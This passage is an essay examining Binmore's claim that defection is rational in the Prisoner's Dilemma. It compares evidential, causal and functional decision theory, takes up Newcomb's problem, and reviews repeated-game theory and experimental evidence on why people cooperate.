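Binmore's own definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't include this requirement. In the same book, he insists that the payoff tables define the game, and the give-or-take table contains no information about how likely Bob is to match Alice. Revealed preference, his method of filling in the table from what Alice would choose if she knew Bob's move, doesn't add the requirement either.

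Suppose that Alice follows evidential theory and is playing against an exact copy of herself. If she already knew that the copy had cooperated, she couldn't learn anything more about its move from her own, so she would compare $3 with $2 and defect. If she knew that it had defected, she would compare $1 with nothing and defect again. By Binmore's own definition of the payoffs, these two choices make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet Alice cooperates in this game when she doesn't know the copy's move, because she then compares $2 with $1.

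Binmore would call a player inconsistent if she would defect on learning the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperates when she doesn't know it. He is relying on the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would do something whichever way a question turned out, you should do it before you know the answer. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that the principle holds only if your act doesn't affect the probability of either answer, a restriction it credits to Pearl and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. I don't think the restriction settles much, because whether it applies here depends on what "affect" means.

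If an act affects only what it causes, Alice's move doesn't change the probability that Bob cooperates, so she should defect. But the principle doesn't apply to her if an act also affects whatever it is evidence for.

The economist Giacomo Bonanno studied this assumption in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), another chapter in Peterson's collection. In his models, Alice's beliefs about Bob's move can vary with the move she is considering. If she believes that Bob will match her move, cooperating has the higher expected payoff for her. Theorists who want to rule this out must also assume that her beliefs about Bob's move stay the same whichever move she considers.

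Binmore can add that requirement and reserve the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" for games that meet it. But then his conclusion applies only to players who treat their moves as unrelated. Someone who faces a copy of herself still has to choose, and renaming her game doesn't help her decide.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a closely related puzzle, Newcomb's problem, famous in 1969. In Binmore's version, Alice can take either the first of two boxes or both. The second box contains $1. Bob, who always predicts her choice correctly, has already put $2 in the first box if he predicted that she would take only that one. Otherwise, he has left it empty. Whatever he did, she gets $1 more by taking both. Yet she leaves with $2 if she takes only the first box and $1 if she takes both.

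Alice's payoffs are the same as in the give-or-take game, with the $2 in the first box replacing Bob's gift. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. A copy of Alice plays the predictor's role because its move reliably indicates hers, and each player in effect decides whether to fill the other's box. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if Lewis is right, Newcomb problems are much less exotic than they look.

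Binmore thinks that Newcomb's problem is contradictory, and that Nozick could equally well have used it to show that 2 + 2 = 5. The problem assumes that Bob acts first, that he knows what Alice will do, and that both options are really open to her, and Binmore thinks these can't all be true.

If Bob sees the other player's choice before he fills the box, he moves after her, and taking both boxes no longer dominates. If he moves first, without knowing her choice, taking both does dominate, but nothing guarantees that his move will match hers. Binmore sees no paradox in playing these two games differently.

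Whether the assumptions conflict depends on what counts as having a choice. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) contrasts a strong notion of free choice, which requires people's decisions to be independent of each other, with a weaker one, which requires only that a person could have acted otherwise. Under the weaker notion, Bob can correctly predict that Alice will take one box even though she could take both.

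An imperfect predictor avoids the problem. If Bob is right 90% of the time, the evidential value of taking one box is $1.80 and that of taking both is $1.20. Binmore accepts that a game with an imperfect predictor can meet all three assumptions, but he builds it by adding chance moves that sometimes stop Alice from choosing differently from Bob. Whenever she is free to choose, taking both boxes still gets her an extra dollar. But a predictor could also predict well by studying how she thinks, which would leave her free to choose every time. Binmore concludes that nothing can make it optimal to play a strongly dominated strategy, which is the claim evidential theorists deny.

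According to Fourny, David Wolpert and Gregory Benford showed in 2013 that the two sides model the problem with incompatible sets of probabilities. This is close to Binmore's claim that the two sides are analysing different games, but Wolpert and Benford regard both answers as acceptable.

José Luis Bermúdez, who also has a chapter in Peterson's collection, denies Lewis's claim that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. He argues that the considerations that make the game a Newcomb problem also show that it isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Alice is confident that Bob will choose as she does, she no longer takes seriously the outcomes in which their choices differ. This argument supports Binmore only if a player's beliefs help define her game. Binmore says the payoff table alone defines it, so he can't use the argument.

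Functional agents complicate the test that evidential agents passed. Suppose Alice's copy moves without any information, and she alone then learns what he did. He never had to work out how to respond to such news, so his move doesn't depend on how she responds. If Alice is a functional agent, she would therefore defect whether he cooperated or defected, so she fits Binmore's definition too.

But suppose that Bob chose by predicting her response. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills the first box only if he expects the agent to take that box alone when she sees that both are full. With Binmore's amounts, an evidential agent who saw the $2 would take all $3. A perfect predictor would foresee this and leave the first box empty, so she would get only $1, and she would pay not to see inside the boxes. A functional agent would take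 only the $2, even though she could see the other dollar.

If we inferred her payoffs from that choice, we would have to rank $2 above $3, and she would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. That seems to be a fault in the method, since she likes money as much as anyone. So a functional agent fits Binmore's definition only if Bob's move doesn't depend on how she would respond to learning it.

### The case against functional decision theory

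Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on results. Copies get $2 each if they cooperate and $1 each if they defect. Causal theorists such as James Joyce answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can say much the same about copies, arguing that the defector could never have got more than $1, whereas the cooperator could have had $3 and settled for $2. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards people for what they choose, not for how they reason, so anyone can get the money by predictably taking one box.

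Causal theory also gives inconsistent advice over time. Suppose Alice knows on Monday that a machine will copy her on Tuesday, and she can take a pill that will make her, and therefore her copy, cooperate. Causal theory recommends the pill, because it would cause both of them to cooperate. If she has no pill, it recommends on Wednesday that she defect. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory of rationality shouldn't advise people to stop following it. Joyce accepts the inconsistency, and Parfit's example of a robbery victim gives his position some support, since it shows that people can benefit from making themselves irrational.

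Functional theory also has problems. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a choice between two boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb that kills the agent, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. Functional theory recommends the left box, because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb in it. MacAskill finds this absurd because this agent can see the bomb.

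In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So the theory recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist in his position, which is awkward because the theory's main selling point is its results.

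The two examples show that Alice can't adopt functional theory just because she likes its advice about playing against her copy, though neither shows that she should defect in that case.

A deeper difficulty is working out what depends on Alice's decision procedure. If the procedure recommends cooperating, it does so by logical necessity, so Alice has to imagine something impossible when she asks what would happen if it recommended defecting. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal theory. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which procedure a physical object is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. It computes the same thing as ours if the sign means "positive" there, but something different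 if it means "negative". This problem doesn't arise for an exact copy of Alice, but it is much harder to say whether a stranger who reasons somewhat as she does is running the same procedure.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* is one of two papers from 2026 that try to make the dispute more precise. It objects that philosophers often treat causal diagrams as informal aids, and proposes structural equations, which state how each variable in a problem depends on the others. These equations would make it clearer what Alice's move causes, but they wouldn't settle whether she should also consider what depends on her reasoning.

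*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends causal theory by starting with a simpler case and building up to Newcomb's problem. In the first case, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. In the next case, the lesion changes people's decision rule. The paper argues that smoking is still right, and that functional theorists should agree, because what other people with the same rule decide makes no difference to a smoker. Critics of causal theory then have to say at which step toward Newcomb's problem they start to disagree with it. Functional theorists can answer that they disagree once someone else's move depends on the same reasoning as their own, as a copy's does.

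## If defection is rational, why do people cooperate?

People cooperate every day, though hardly anyone plays against a copy of themselves. If defecting is as obviously right as Binmore thinks, we need to explain both why people cooperate and why so many clever people are reluctant to believe him. He thinks the explanation is much the same for both.

In his 2015 chapter, Binmore blames the resistance on how often following the crowd makes sense. The simplest example in *Game Theory* is driving. Suppose Alice and Bob approach each other on a road, and each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't. If everybody else drives on the left, Alice's best reply is to drive on the left too, and the same goes for the right. Both conventions are Nash equilibria, and any argument for one is an equally good argument for the other. When Sweden switched to the right in September 1967, the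 best reply changed overnight for every driver in the country.

In the give-or-take game, unlike in driving, Alice should take whether everybody else gives or takes, so the popularity of giving is no reason for her to give. When Binmore's mother told him to suppose that everybody behaved like him, she was asking about a hypothetical, whereas a driver responds to what other people are actually doing.

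This diagnosis is kinder than the one in Binmore's earlier *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), which attributed the fallacious proofs that cooperation is rational to a wish to believe that people are fundamentally nice. Either explanation may fit some followers of Kant, but not an evidential decision theorist, who doesn't care what everybody does and would cooperate with her copy even if she thought they were both nasty.

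### Playing again tomorrow

Binmore thinks that human social life consists mostly of games that people play over and over, and that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor model of it. In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, another chapter in Peterson's collection, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) are also sceptical of the game's usefulness. They note that writers have used it to explain things as different as business strategy, gender relations and animal behaviour.

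Suppose that Alice and Bob play the give-or-take game every day and never know which day will be the last. Both use a strategy called GRIM, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. If Alice always cooperates, she gets 2, 2, 2 and so on. If she defects today, she gets 3 today and at best 1 on every later day. Let d be the weight she gives to tomorrow's round compared with today's, which depends on how patient she is and how likely they are to play again. The two plans are worth:

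- cooperate: 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)
- defect: 3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when d, the weight of each round relative to the one before, is 1/2 or more. By defecting, Alice gains a dollar today and loses a dollar in every later round. If each round counts half as much as the one before, those later dollars are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to one dollar. If she values future dollars as much as present ones, she gains nothing by defecting as long as there is at least a 50% chance each day of playing again.

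Cooperation depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. If they know that Saturday is the last day, they will both defect on Saturday. Nothing they do on Friday can then affect Saturday, so they will defect on Friday too, and so on back to the first day.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because they all seemed to know it before anyone claimed it. If the players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again, an equilibrium can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player, on average, at least what that player could get if the others tried to minimize it. In the give-or-take game, this minimum is $1, because the worst Bob can do is defect, and Alice can then get $1 by defecting too. Steady cooperation gives them $2 each, so they can sustain it without outside enforcement.

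Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, credits the idea of reciprocity to David Hume, who wrote that he would do someone a service without any real kindness because he foresaw that the other would return it. Few people punish as harshly as the GRIM strategy, which never cooperates again after a single defection. Antwerp's diamond traders shut out anyone they suspect of cheating, but neighbours usually punish each other with a gruffer greeting or a shoulder turned slightly away, often without either side noticing.

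Steady cooperation is only one of many equilibria that the folk theorem allows in the repeated game. Constant defection is another, and Andreozzi (2022) points out in *Ken Binmore* that lopsided arrangements are too. Alice could defect every third day while Bob always cooperates, so that she averages $2.33 a day and he averages $1.33. If Bob is patient, he will accept this, because the alternative is $1 a day forever. So people need a way to settle on one equilibrium, and Binmore thinks fairness evolved for this purpose. He compares it to the rule about which side of the road to drive on, since having some way to settle the matter is better than having none.

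Following the crowd can make sense when a game is repeated. If everybody in a village cooperates and shuns anyone who doesn't, Alice's best reply is to cooperate too. Someone used to living like that could easily apply the same reasoning to a game played once, where it doesn't work.

The theorem also assumes that people notice when someone defects. Binmore finds this reasonable for bands of hunter-gatherers and for small towns, but not for big cities, and he admits that game theorists have made little progress with the problem. As an example, he notes that filling stations increasingly make drivers pay before they fill up.

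Experiments support part of this account. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from experiments on indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Subjects were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but this didn't guarantee cooperation. *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2021) reanalyses twelve experiments and finds that some subjects were defectors, some were cautious cooperators and some were strong cooperators.

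### Helping relatives

Relatives can cooperate without repeated play. The biologist Bill Hamilton saw that a gene can spread by making an animal help its relatives, because they may carry the same gene. Relatedness, r, is the probability that a recently mutated gene in one animal is also in the other. It is 1 for identical twins, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Hamilton's rule is that evolution favours helping when r times the benefit to the relative exceeds the loss to the helper.

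In the give-or-take game, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a gene for giving benefits overall when the players' relatedness, r, is above 1/2. The gene would do well between identical twins, break even between full siblings and lose between cousins. (Binmore's own example in *Game Theory* has different payoffs, which lead siblings to a mixture of cooperation and defection.) Once we count the copies of the gene in both bodies, identical twins are playing what Binmore calls the Prisoner's Delight rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

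Binmore also uses the rule to explain why people are kind to strangers. Everyone in an ancestral band of hunter-gatherers was somehow related, so it doesn't surprise him that most of us will make small sacrifices for people we don't know. The sacrifices would have to be small, because under the rule, helping a cousin is worthwhile only if the cousin gains more than eight times what the helper loses.

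### Strangers in the laboratory

In experiments, many people cooperate with strangers even when they have nothing to gain from it later. Binmore reports in *Game Theory* that inexperienced subjects cooperate a little more than half the time, but only about 10% still cooperate after about ten trials. In 2006 he cited two surveys, by the economists John Ledyard and David Sally, for the claim that 90% of subjects end up contributing nothing.

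Ledyard's survey *Public Goods* (1993) covers public goods games, which are usually Prisoner's Dilemmas with more players and more choices. In a simple example from the survey, four students get $5 each and put as much of it as they like into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. A student gets back only 50 cents for each dollar she puts in, so she does best to put in nothing, but if they all put in everything, they each go home with $10. Groups generally contribute between 40% and 60% of their money.

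Two experiments in the survey fit Binmore's figures well. Contributions fell from 50% to 9% in one and from 68% to 8% in the other. These percentages are shares of the money, though, so they don't show how many people gave nothing.

A third experiment, which Isaac, Walker and Thomas published in 1984, gives Binmore less support. Groups of four or ten played for ten rounds. When each token a player contributed was worth 30% as much to her as a token she kept, contributions fell from 43% to 17%. When it was worth 75% as much, they fell only from 60% to 57%.

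The give-or-take game is closer to the second case. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $3, which they can keep or turn into $2 for each player. Their payoffs are then $2 higher than those in the give-or-take table, and the return on contributing is two-thirds. The comparison isn't exact, because in a larger group each contribution also benefits more people. But it gives some reason to doubt that cooperation in Binmore's example would fall to a tenth.

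In these experiments, subjects stayed with the same group, so some may have cooperated early on to encourage the others. James Andreoni tested this in 1988 with groups of five. "Partners" stayed together for ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled "Strangers" after every round. Strangers were closer to playing a series of one-shot games and had less reason to think about the future, yet they contributed more. Their contributions fell from 51% of their tokens in the first round to 24% in the tenth, while Partners' fell from 48% to 12%. Ledyard suggests that Strangers may have learned more slowly because their groups kept changing.

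A 1992 version of Sally's survey, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), covered 130 experimental treatments from 37 studies, according to Ledyard. People cooperated more when they talked more often and when the experimenter asked them for promises. In a 1977 experiment, 31% of subjects contributed without communication and 71% with it. If players cared only about money, unenforceable promises shouldn't have made a difference.

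Binmore attributes cooperation to habit. He thinks a new game reminds people of the repeated games they play at home, where cooperating is an equilibrium, and that they follow the norm from home until they learn otherwise from experience. He compares them to a sailor who still rolls with the waves after stepping ashore.

Binmore's best example comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game with the Orma, an East African people. Her assistants recognised it at once as *harambee*, a village collection for projects such as building a school. Villagers strictly enforce contributions to a harambee, but nobody could punish anyone in the game. Ensminger suggested that the resemblance may have prompted the Orma to contribute so generously. As Binmore notes, they played only once, so the example supports his account of why beginners cooperate but can't show that they would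 have stopped contributing if they had kept playing.

Other results in Ledyard's survey suggest that some early cooperation is a mistake that people correct by playing rather than by thinking. Subjects cooperated 35.9% of the time when they had 24 hours to consider their choice and 35.6% when they had five minutes. In another experiment, a more detailed payoff table reduced average contributions from 34% to 20%.

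Holt, Johnson and Schmidtz (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, also from Peterson's collection, emphasize instead that people don't behave as game theory predicts, which they count among the more robust findings of experimental economics. They agree that cooperation in repeated games usually decays and tends to collapse in the last round if the players know it is the last, but they note that it typically stays above zero. The last-round collapse is good evidence for Binmore because it suggests that many people had been cooperating for the sake of future rounds, but the cooperation that remains is harder for him to explain.

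### Do people care about each other?

In comments on Binmore's book *Natural Justice* (2005), Herbert Gintis and Paul Seabright argue that he underrates people's concern for others. According to Binmore, they believe that evolution has given us a liking for returning favours, even when we gain nothing from it. Gintis also objects that watching and punishing cheats is too burdensome for the folk theorem to explain human cooperation. Binmore answers that his neighbours in a small village enjoyed keeping an eye on him, and that people who won't shun a cheat risk being shunned themselves.

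An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter seems to count against Binmore. In an ordinary public goods game, nearly everyone had stopped contributing after ten rounds. When players could pay a little to make someone else lose more, they learned to cooperate, even though punishing someone they would never meet again cost them money. Binmore replies that the players need only be a little angry with free riders. If the group punishes only the worst offender, nobody wants to be the worst, and the punishers share a small cost. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that people care about something besides their own money. Binmore accepts that they do and disputes only how much they care.

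Binmore makes a similar point about an experiment in which employers could pay generous wages and workers could respond with extra effort. In 16 of the 26 final rounds where a worker could have returned the favour, the worker did as little as possible. Binmore thinks a few people who really like to reciprocate are enough to keep such a market going, because selfish players gain by imitating them until near the end. But in the other ten rounds, workers apparently did return the favour, even though there were no later rounds in which they could benefit from doing so.

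Andreozzi reviews later experiments that asked subjects how much they would contribute if they could choose after everyone else. More than half would contribute if most of the others did, and about 30% would give nothing whatever the others did. This could explain why contributions fall, since people who are willing to match others will stop contributing when they see free riders. It could also explain why cooperation recovers when the experimenter forms new groups, which would be surprising if the subjects had learned to defect.

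But many subjects also matched the contributions of computers that gave at random, which suggests confusion more than concern for others. When Andreozzi and his colleagues repeated the question in every round, about 60% of subjects were answering selfishly by the tenth. So learning matters, as Binmore thought, though 60% is well short of his 90%.

### When the payoffs are money

The questions in these experiments are very close to the ones Binmore uses to fill in a payoff table. Someone who would cooperate if she knew the other player would cooperate isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma as he defines it, so her cooperation isn't evidence against his claim that defecting is rational.

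For the same reason, Binmore can't use the decline in cooperation to support that claim. If nine subjects in ten end up keeping their money, they have come to act as if they cared mainly about money, but it doesn't follow that doing anything else would be irrational.

A better test is to find people who defect when they know the other player's move, whichever it is, and see what they do when they don't know it. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, subjects cooperated 3% of the time when told that the other player had defected, 16% when told that the other had cooperated, and 37% when told nothing. So some people cooperate in what Binmore would have to accept as a real Prisoner's Dilemma. He would call them inconsistent. An evidential decision theorist would first ask whether they took their own choice as a sign of what the other player would do.
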